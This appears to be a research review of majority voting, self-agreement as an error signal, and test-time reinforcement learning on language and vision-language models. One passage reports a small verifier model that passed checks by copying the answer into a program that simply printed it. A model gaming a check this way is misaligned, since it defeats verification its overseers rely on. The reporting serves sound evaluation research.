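If a model's most common answer is wrong, majority voting is less accurate than asking once. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 50% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "Melbourne" 20%. One sample is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time. If the shares of Sydney and Canberra were reversed, voting would raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 97%.

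Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared voting over 64 samples with taking a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 to 70 percentage points.

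The count includes questions where voting lowers accuracy only slightly. If a model gets a question right in 2% of samples, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by about two points, but the question counts the same as one where accuracy falls by 40 points. Both models are also small and old, and Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

A developer would like to vote only where voting helps. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question and reached 48.6% for Qwen, although choosing and scoring on the same samples probably inflated that figure by a few points. He then tried to choose the number without the key. His agreement rule took eight samples, accepted the majority answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voted over all 64. This reached 36.8%, slightly below plain voting, but used about a third fewer samples.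 None of 22 variants did meaningfully better than plain voting.

The rule could hardly have improved accuracy, because it returns a majority answer in either case. To do better, it would have to detect when the majority was wrong, and agreement was a poor guide to that. When at least 75% of all samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. When agreement was below 50%, Llama's majority answer was right slightly more often, 30.4% of the time.

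Larger models also repeat wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's agreement was 0.8 or higher in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The samples came from students' own runs, and nobody recorded the exact model version, so the 48% is approximate.

Bahuguna also tested token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. He averaged it over the whole response, which had about 602 reasoning tokens and one answer token. The average was 0.2232, compared with 0.2237 without the answer token, so it measured how predictable the model's prose was.

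He therefore looked at the answer token alone, using new samples from Qwen. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next best. Across all questions, high confidence was slightly more common among right answers (82%) than wrong ones (76%). But voting has to choose between samples for the same question, and among those there was no detectable difference.

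Bahuguna infers that the model's answer is already fixed by the time it writes the letter, so the samples differ in their reasoning but not in their final confidence. He does not explain why agreement failed.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing its parameters. He tested the 8B and 32B versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. The experiment also included four other models and produced 74,944 samples in total.

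He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. The table gives the average match probability over questions with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
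| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons. Four of the differences are small enough that each could be due to chance, so the evidence is that all ten point in the same direction.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the questions they still got wrong were probably harder. To rule this out as the cause, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. All nine comparisons with enough questions again showed an increase, with a median of 0.12.

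With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but those errors were more alike. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% with reasoning off to 14% with it on. Agreement among samples still ranked answers well, but a little worse with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

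**Answer probability.** Althoubi also fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the probability the model gives its final answer. For the 8B model, that probability had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a higher answer probability therefore predicted a higher chance of error when the other five signals were held fixed. For the 32B model, the weight was negative in both modes. A monitor tuned in one mode may therefore give this signal the wrong sign in the other.

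Weighting votes by confidence did not help either. In 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, Althoubi found no significant improvement over plain voting. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

### Is the right answer among the samples?

Some wrong majority answers could be corrected by choosing another of the sampled answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this is possible by drawing 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so no method that only selects among the samples could succeed in the other 57%.

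Samples can disagree with each other even when none of them is right. Ma and Zhang drew eight more responses for each question. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and all eight did in 8%. Across all questions, all eight repeated the original answer in 48% of cases. These figures imply that about 4% of the answers repeated by all eight were wrong. Agreement is therefore much better evidence that an answer is right on these questions, where the answer can be any number, than on GPQA Diamond.

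They also tried replacing the majority answer when enough new responses agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model changed the answer in at most 1% of cases. Running programs written by the model worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. The model still has to translate the question into code correctly, but a computer does the calculation.

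### Checking with a second model

Another model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this to improve their probe. They run the answer through a second model, use another probe to turn that model's activations into a score, and combine the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same one. A larger second model from a different family worked best. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations, which suggests that part of the gain comes from the second model's greater knowledge.

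Two strong models can share many more errors. In the finance tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have produced about 45 such items. If the two models made consistent errors on these items as often as in the whole experiment, roughly 70% of each model's consistent errors were shared. Tan and colleagues found 9.6%, but they counted an error as shared only if both models gave the same wrong answer. The finance tests also differ in that most questions are multiple choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong, and any mistake in the answer key counts against both models.

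Ma and Zhang found that a second model could correct many of a weaker model's answers, but they could not show that any pair did better than its stronger member alone. With Qwen3-30B as the helper, DeepSeek's R1-8B gained 14 percentage points at the loosest setting and still scored slightly below Qwen3-30B. A developer who can run the stronger model as a checker should therefore try it for answering first. The weaker model can still help flag possible errors when its answer differs from the stronger model's.

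### Why models repeat wrong answers

Reasoning is the only cause that these experiments isolate. Althoubi kept the weights fixed, so the extra matching must come from writing out the reasoning. He suggests that the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it gives one, but he did not observe this directly. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models were not reasoning models and still agreed on wrong answers.

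Multiple-choice formats contribute to repeated wrong answers in at least two ways. They offer few wrong options, so even random errors often match, and models may prefer options in a particular position. According to Althoubi, when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement was probably on position rather than content.

Lucky guesses also limit how well any confidence score can do on such questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options and an accuracy of 38.6%, as for Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond, K is (0.386 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 18%. More than half of the model's right answers are then guesses, which look the same as wrong guesses. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.605 here, and Althoubi calculates that no score based on the model's output could exceed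 0.735.

A fixed preference for one wrong answer statistically explains much of the agreement. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used some of GPT-4.1's runs to estimate how often it chose each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. In other runs with a wrong majority, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, which has no answer choices. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The analysis does not show where the preference comes from.

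**Misconceptions in the training text** are the most intuitive source of repeated wrong answers, and the "Sydney" example assumes such a misconception. Tan and colleagues propose this source and a second one, biases from later training on human-approved answers, but they tested neither and call for controlled experiments.

**Training that sharpens answers** may make a model's wrong answers more alike, and some indirect evidence supports this. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, reduced the variety of ways the model continued its reasoning. They examined only reasoning that led to right answers, so the effect on wrong answers remains a conjecture.

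### What a monitor can do with agreement alone

If a monitor accepted answers with a consistency of at least 0.8, and the error rates matched those in the finance results, about 870 out of 10,000 answers would be wrong.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 1,026 | 346 | 34% |
| Accepted | 8,974 | 524 | 5.8% |

The flagged answers are worth checking, since one in three is wrong. Accepting only the rest cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But most of the errors are among the accepted answers, and in a self-training loop they would become pseudo-labels. A person would have to read about 17 accepted answers to find each error.

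Comparing models by consistency carries a similar risk. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Consistency did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. The sample has to include accepted answers, because a team that reviews only flagged cases never sees them. If the true error rate among accepted answers is 5.8%, a random 200 of them will contain about 12 errors. They propose that developers publish the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that the filter accepts, and how often those errors are identical across every version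 of the question.

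## A controlled experiment: charts redrawn without changing their meaning

In studies of rewording and resampling, a paraphrase may change the question, and the answer key may be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, the August 2026 paper that is the source of the thresholds for diffuse errors, avoids both problems by using charts. If a program draws the same table of numbers twice, once with blue bars and once with green, the two charts mean the same thing. The program can also compute the right answer from the numbers, so nobody has to write a key by hand.

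The models in this experiment are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text.

### One question, eight drawings

The published data, *RENDEQ*, include a bar chart with the values South 93.8, Site D 92.8, Q4 82.5, Site C 8.2 and Q3 5.3. The question is which category has the highest value, and the answer is "South". A model that misreads one bar slightly may answer "Site D". The program draws the chart eight times, varying the plotting library (the software that produces the picture), colours, gridlines, proportions, font size and other details.

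The questions cover seven chart types: bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line, scatter, pie, and charts with a logarithmic axis. Khanbayov and Kurban generated three independent sets of 350 questions, so each model answered 1,050 questions on 8,400 drawings. They turned random sampling off, so a changed answer must come from the drawing. About 30% of the answers are numbers, which count as right if they are within 5% of the true value. For these, the median of the eight readings replaces the majority answer, and agreement is the share of readings within 5% of the median.

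### How well agreement found the errors

The models gave at least two different answers on 59% to 73% of the questions.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one drawing | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Accuracy, vote over eight samples of one drawing | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy, vote over eight drawings | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| AUROC of agreement over eight drawings | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
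| AUROC of token probability | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Agreement across redrawn charts detected errors better than token probability on two models and tied with it on the third. Combining the two beat token probability alone on all three. Voting over redrawn charts raised accuracy by five to six points, while voting over repeated samples of one drawing gained almost nothing. Agreement over repeated samples was also worse at detecting errors, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 lower than agreement across redrawn charts.

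The scoring favors agreement, though. For the AUROC, a question counted as right only if the model answered more than half of the eight drawings correctly. This is almost impossible if the most common answer has four votes or fewer, even when that answer is right, so questions with low agreement were almost always counted as errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most common answer was right on 70.1% of questions, but only 64.8% counted as right, a gap of 56 questions. If all 56 had an agreement of 0.5, relabelling them as right would lower the AUROC from 0.86 to about 0.80. The same correction gives about 0.79 and 0.85 for the other two models. The scores for token probability would probably change too, so it is unclear how much of agreement's lead would remain.

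This choice doesn't affect unanimous answers. The model gave the same answer for all eight drawings in 1,095 of the 3,150 model-question pairs, and about 11% of those answers were wrong.

### The plotting library

The program picks each style setting at random, so the effect of each one can be measured separately. Pairs of drawings got different answers 45.7% of the time when they came from different plotting libraries, and 35.5% of the time when they came from the same one. The next largest effect was 4 points, for the labels on the bars. Turning the bars sideways added 2 points, and no other factor had an effect distinguishable from chance. A tester who varied only the colours would have found the models much more stable than they are. Khanbayov and Kurban concede that changing the library is less purely cosmetic than changing a colour, and they had too few questions drawn entirely in one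 library to measure agreement without library changes.

A software fault revealed how much the plotting library matters. Plotly, one of the two libraries used, exported its pictures through a script that failed if a folder name contained a space, as one did in this experiment. The generator then drew the chart with Matplotlib, the other library, and recorded the substitution in a log that nobody checked, so all three question sets contained no Plotly drawings. On these data, token probability beat agreement on every model, the reverse of an earlier run's result.

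The researchers looked for the cause in their tie-breaking code, the numerical precision of the models and the model files. They found it only when they tried to calculate the effect of the library and had nothing to compare. After the repair, agreement was ahead again. A model that sees eight nearly identical pictures is unlikely to change a wrong answer, so agreement detects errors less well when a test has too little variety. This problem can't be seen from the agreement scores alone.

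### Wrong answers that survive every redrawing

L, which measures how widely wrong answers scatter, was low. Among false majorities on questions with non-numerical answers, its median was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2. At an L of 1.33, agreement has to exceed 0.75 to certify an answer, so half of the Qwen models' false majorities on these questions need at least that much. Eight drawings give only a rough estimate of L for any one question.

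The paper contradicts itself here, because its list of limitations states that L has not been measured. The list also states that the 5% tolerance was never varied, although an appendix includes results for values from 1% to 10%. The list was probably written before the later analyses.

The repeated errors clustered in a few chart types. Scatter plots produced 150 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 215 false majorities. Across the three models, token probability was clearly better than agreement on scatter plots (0.90 against 0.80) and stacked bars (0.91 against 0.83), while agreement was clearly better on logarithmic axes (0.97 against 0.84). Pooling all the charts would hide the fact that agreement is weakest on the types where the models most often repeat a mistake.

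These results all come from one generator of artificial charts. Khanbayov and Kurban did not test real charts, and their models date from 2024 and early 2025. They also left out semantic entropy and did not compare redrawing with ordinary image changes such as blurring, so the benefit of guaranteeing that a chart's meaning stays exactly the same has been argued for but not measured.

### Training the model on its majority answers

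Agreement was a fair guide to correctness on these charts, so majority answers might be reasonable pseudo-labels. The researchers tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

1. The model answers each question on eight drawings, and its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The model trains on 250 questions about bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts, in three passes. The method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.
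3. The researchers test it on these five chart types and on 100 questions about pie charts and logarithmic axes, which it did not train on.

They ran the procedure five times, three times on the first question set and once on each of the others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Run | Training types, one drawing | Training types, vote | Held-out types, one drawing | Held-out types, vote |
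|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first run | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Set 1, second run | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Set 1, third run | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Set 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Set 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

On the held-out types, agreement rose and accuracy fell in every run. Under voting, accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points. The paper reports the rise in agreement only in a figure caption and has no table showing its size.

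The results on the training types are less dramatic but still discouraging. Before training, voting across drawings was almost six points more accurate than answering from a single drawing. A model that learned to give its majority answer on every drawing should therefore have gained up to that much on single drawings. The trained model gained a point or less in two runs and lost accuracy in three.

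Wrong labels probably caused some of the damage. If the training charts were typical, about three in ten pseudo-labels were wrong. The share must have been much higher for scatter plots, because the model answered only 20% to 32% of those questions correctly from one drawing. After training, its accuracy on scatter plots stayed about the same on the first question set and fell to between 0% and 6% on the other two. Training on a majority answer strengthens that answer whether or not it is right, as the proofs about concentration suggest.

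Wrong labels explain the drop on pie charts less well, because the model never trained on pie charts. Three passes over 250 questions may have damaged its other skills regardless of the labels. The paper doesn't report a control run with the correct answers as labels, which would settle this. If such a run also lost ten points or more on pie charts, the cause would be the training settings rather than the majority answers.

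Training also changed how well agreement detected errors. On the training types, its AUROC fell in every run, by 0.01 to 0.12, so it became a worse guide on the charts where the model had learned to agree with itself. On the held-out types, its AUROC rose in every run, by 0.01 to 0.10. That rise shows only that agreement became slightly better at ranking the remaining right answers above the wrong ones, though Khanbayov and Kurban take it as a sign of growing self-consistency.

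### A similar recipe that reported gains

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports the opposite result, with gains across nine benchmarks. The method makes 16 altered versions of each image and question, for example by rotating the image and adding typing errors to the text. At every step, the model averages its probabilities for the next token over all 16 versions and picks the most probable one. The finished text is the pseudo-label. The model trains on it briefly, repeats the process and gives its final answer. The researchers restore the original parameters before the next question.

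These are the scores of their main model, SmolVLM2-2.2B. The middle column shows what averaging achieves without any training.

| Benchmark | Original model | Averaging only | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench (text in images) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
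| MME-RealWorld (detailed scenes) | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER (yes-or-no questions) | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| OCRVQA (text in images) | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA (scenes) | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| COCO (captions) | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Mean | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

The mean rose by 6.5 points, but training left the model below its original score on three benchmarks. OCRVQA, GQA and COCO account for about 93% of the total gain. OCRVQA and GQA count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one, so a score of 0.0 on 1,000 questions suggests the model was writing its answers in the wrong form. The COCO score measures word overlap with captions written by people, so it can rise when a model changes its phrasing. On the other six benchmarks the average gain was under one point, and on five of those six, averaging alone did better than averaging followed by training.

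The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. On ChartQA, the benchmark closest to the redrawn charts, the 2.2B model gained 2.5 points, a small gain given that each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The smallest model, with 256 million parameters, fell from 65.1% to 55.1%.

The most important difference may be that Kaya and colleagues restored the model's parameters after each answer, whereas the chart experiment kept the changes. They restored them because a model that keeps training on its own answers can lose skills it rarely uses, which is one possible explanation for the losses on pie charts. Restoring the parameters also means that a bad pseudo-label spoils only one answer. The test in the chart experiment included chart types the model had not practised. Kaya and colleagues also averaged token probabilities instead of counting whole answers, altered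 the wording as well as the image, adjusted all the parameters in very small steps and used smaller models.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Khanbayov and Kurban say that their result is not a replication of the earlier one and does not refute it, and the inversion comes from one model, one generator and one training configuration. All five runs showed a loss, but its size varied almost threefold. Repeating their training with the parameters restored after every question would take little compute and would test whether the lasting changes caused the loss.

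## Training experiments: rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The chart-reading model lost accuracy when trained on its majority answers, but most experiments of this kind report gains. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write many solutions to each unlabelled question. They then trained the model on the solutions that reached the majority answer, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of their own solutions to prefer the one with the more common answer.

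Huang and colleagues took all their pseudo-labels from the untrained model, so the accuracy of its majority vote was a natural limit on the trained model's accuracy. TTRL removes this limit by taking a new majority vote from the current model whenever a question comes up again in training.

### How the reward works

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a benchmark's questions without using the answer key, then scores it on the same questions.

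1. The model answers a question 64 times with random sampling.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. To save computation, it uses only 32 of the 64 responses.
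5. The slightly changed model answers the question again later, and the vote starts afresh.

In step 4, the algorithm subtracts the average reward for that question from each response's reward. If seven of ten responses match the majority answer, the average is 0.7, so the seven score +0.3 and the other three −0.7. If all ten match, every response scores zero and the question has no effect on the model. TTRL therefore learns only from questions where the model's answers differ, and it neither strengthens nor corrects an error that the model makes every time.

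### Gains by starting accuracy

In the best-known result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four problems to about twelve. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy with a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and its learning curve came close to that of a run rewarded with the answer key.

Zuo and colleagues tested 12 models on AIME 2024. Those that could solve almost none of the problems before training gained almost nothing from it.

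| Accuracy before training | Models | Average gain (points) | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2% | 4 | 1 | −0.8 to +2.5 |
| 4% to 8% | 5 | 10 | +5.4 to +16.1 |
| above 12% | 3 | 22 | +17.5 to +27.3 |

The gain from training depends on more than starting accuracy. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It gained 45 points on the easiest level, starting from 26%, but only 17 points on the hardest, starting from 22%. The number of possible answers may matter too. Averaged over the six main models, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on AMC, where the answers are numbers, but only from 33% to 35% on GPQA Diamond, where the model picks one of four options. GPQA also differs in subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format.

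Some of the gains may come from the model learning to give a clear answer, whether or not the votes are right. On the easiest MATH-500 level, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training, so the untrained model may have known how to solve many of the problems but failed to finish with a clear answer. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) later compared TTRL with a modified vote. In its tests, the untrained Mistral-Nemo scored 3.3% on GPQA. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. TTRL raised its score to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

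Improvements in form would also explain why training on a few questions helps on so many others. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the 30 AIME questions raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%. The model is very unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from 30 unlabelled questions.

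### When the majority is wrong

Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. In other experiments, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training was wrong on 34% of MATH-500 problems and 63% of AIME 2024 problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it was wrong on 25% of MATH-500 problems and 49% of those at the hardest level.

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, sampled 64 responses to each question in a large mathematics dataset and found that the most common answer was much less likely to be right when it had few votes. Even when that answer was wrong, at least one of the 64 responses was often right.

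Sampling more answers corrects a false majority only when that majority came from an unlucky sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these cases from those in which the model's most probable answer is itself wrong.

Liao and colleagues warn that when the most probable answer is wrong, training can produce the feedback loop from the Sydney example, in which the wrong answer wins each vote by a larger margin until the model may stop producing the right one at all. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most proposed remedies treat a wrong pseudo-label as a fixed defect and do not account for how the damage grows during training.

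TTRL sometimes lowers accuracy. Liao and colleagues tried it on logic puzzles with two characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%, with a reported uncertainty of 1.3 points on each figure. There are only four ways to label the two characters, so wrong answers can't spread across many options.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on about 14,000 mathematics questions and tested it on separate benchmarks. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first, then collapsed after about 50 steps. Their results table lists 76.3% on MATH-500 with TTRL, compared with 68.0% for the untrained model, so the 76.3% may come from before the collapse.

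### How training can survive wrong votes

Qwen2.5-Math-7B tripled its accuracy on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of its pseudo-labels were right at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were already right. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. They call a correct reward from a wrong pseudo-label a "lucky hit".

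Suppose that among 64 responses a wrong answer has ten votes, the right answer has four, and the other 50 responses give 50 different wrong answers. Those 50 correctly get a reward of 0, and only the other 14 get the wrong reward, so 78% of the rewards are right. If the wrong answer has 40 votes and the right one has 24, every reward is wrong.

But a model can receive mostly correct rewards on a question without improving on it. In the first case, training makes only the ten wrong responses more likely. If training on one question didn't affect the others, TTRL would reinforce an error on every question where the majority answer is wrong.

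Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a question's own label has little influence on the model's answer to it. Each update sums the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all questions share. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The errors from many wrong labels mostly cancel unless they point the same way.

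They write the majority-vote update as

G(vote) = (1 − β) × G(key) + E,

where G(key) is the update that the real answer key would have produced from the same responses. β is the part of that update that voting fails to deliver, and E is the part of the voting update at right angles to it. A positive β only makes the step smaller, whereas E changes its direction.

If the errors share no direction, E grows with the square root of the number of questions in the batch. The useful part eventually grows in proportion to that number, because right labels on different questions push the model in a partly shared direction. In a large batch, making it four times larger therefore makes the useful part about four times as large and the errors only twice as large. The ratio R of E to G(key) follows

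R² = ε × (s² / t²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Here B is the number of questions, ε is the share with a wrong majority, s is the typical size of one question's error, and t is the typical size of its adjustment under the answer key. ρ and ρₑ measure how far the correct adjustments and the errors, respectively, share a direction, with 0 meaning not at all. Suppose ε = 0.3, s = t and ρ = 0.02. If the errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.22 for 256 questions and 0.12 for 1,024, and it falls towards zero as B grows. If they share a direction as strongly as the correct adjustments do (ρₑ = 0.02), R is 0.35 for 256 questions and 0.32 for 1,024, and it never falls below 0.30.

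Wilson and colleagues tested the argument by calculating the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They compared the directions of these updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They are corrected for the noise of finite batches, so an estimate can slightly exceed 1.

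| Reward | Share of responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key, some rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, some reversed according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key, more reversed according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Randomly reversing a fifth of the rewards did not change the direction of the training update. Reversing the same share by a rule that picked the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones left the update with almost none of its original direction. The errors from majority voting behaved like random errors on all five models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

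The comparison omits questions on which the answer key gives every response the same reward, because they contribute nothing to the answer-key update. This excluded 92 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. On some of these questions, every response is wrong, but majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. On MATH-500, which was not used in training, single-sample accuracy rose by 24 points with majority rewards and 26 with answer-key rewards. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with answer-key rewards. The majority rewards mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably.

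Training corrected some wrong majority answers. On the hardest level, the majority was wrong on 66 questions before training and right on 13 of them afterward, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model never trained on these questions, so the improvement must have come from training on others.

The evidence is weakest for training repeatedly on a small set of questions, which is how TTRL is often used. Wilson and colleagues trained on large batches of varied questions, and they warn that errors may accumulate when questions repeat. Zuo and colleagues went through the same 30 AIME questions 80 times. Wilson and colleagues' training runs were also short and used a single Qwen model, and earlier work had found that Qwen models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

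### Bringing in outside evidence

Developers can try to prevent false majorities by checking answers with something other than the model's own votes. Liao and colleagues add a verifier, a language model that turns each response into a short Python program. If running the program gives the same answer as the response, that response gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose 40 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer and ten give the right one, and each response the verifier confirms counts as five votes. If the verifier confirms eight of the ten right responses, the right answer gets 8 × 5 + 2 = 42 votes and beats the wrong answer's 40. But if the verifier also confirms one of the wrong responses, the wrong answer gets 39 + 5 = 44 votes and wins. The extra votes help the right answer whenever the verifier confirms a larger share of the right responses than of the wrong ones, but the gap between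 the two shares must be wide to overturn a large wrong majority.

Tool verification beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 2.3 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%, a difference of one or two problems. On the logic puzzles, where a solver program checked the answers, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas plain TTRL had lowered it.

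Using a model as its own verifier also beat plain TTRL on all three models tested, so the benefit doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model. On AIME, a small verifier reached 20.8% when it could run programs, but 18.3% when it only read the responses.

A verifier with only 0.5 billion parameters lowered average accuracy to 14.3%, from 15.7% under plain TTRL. It often copied the answer it was supposed to check into a program that printed it, so the check agreed with the answer without testing it. Even the standard verifier judged only about 73% of responses correctly, and counting only verified responses worked less well than giving them extra votes. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most factual questions.

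### Reshaping the vote

RESTRAIN (Yu and colleagues) and CoRE (Mehrish and Vascon) try to get more information out of the responses the model has already produced, without using outside evidence.

**RESTRAIN** makes three changes to TTRL.

- Every answer serves as a pseudo-label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes, so the majority answer doesn't take everything.
- If the most common answer has fewer than three of 16 votes, training makes all 16 responses less likely.
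- Questions on which the untrained model agreed with itself count more. These weights stay fixed, so rising agreement during training cannot increase them.

After RESTRAIN training on the 14,000 mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.0% before training, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with the answer key. Much of the lead over TTRL comes from one benchmark, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and training with the key scored 73.7%. On the other five, the averages are 38.7% for TTRL, 44.9% for RESTRAIN and 46.9% for the key. With a second model, RESTRAIN beat TTRL by 5.2 points but was 3.8 points behind the key.

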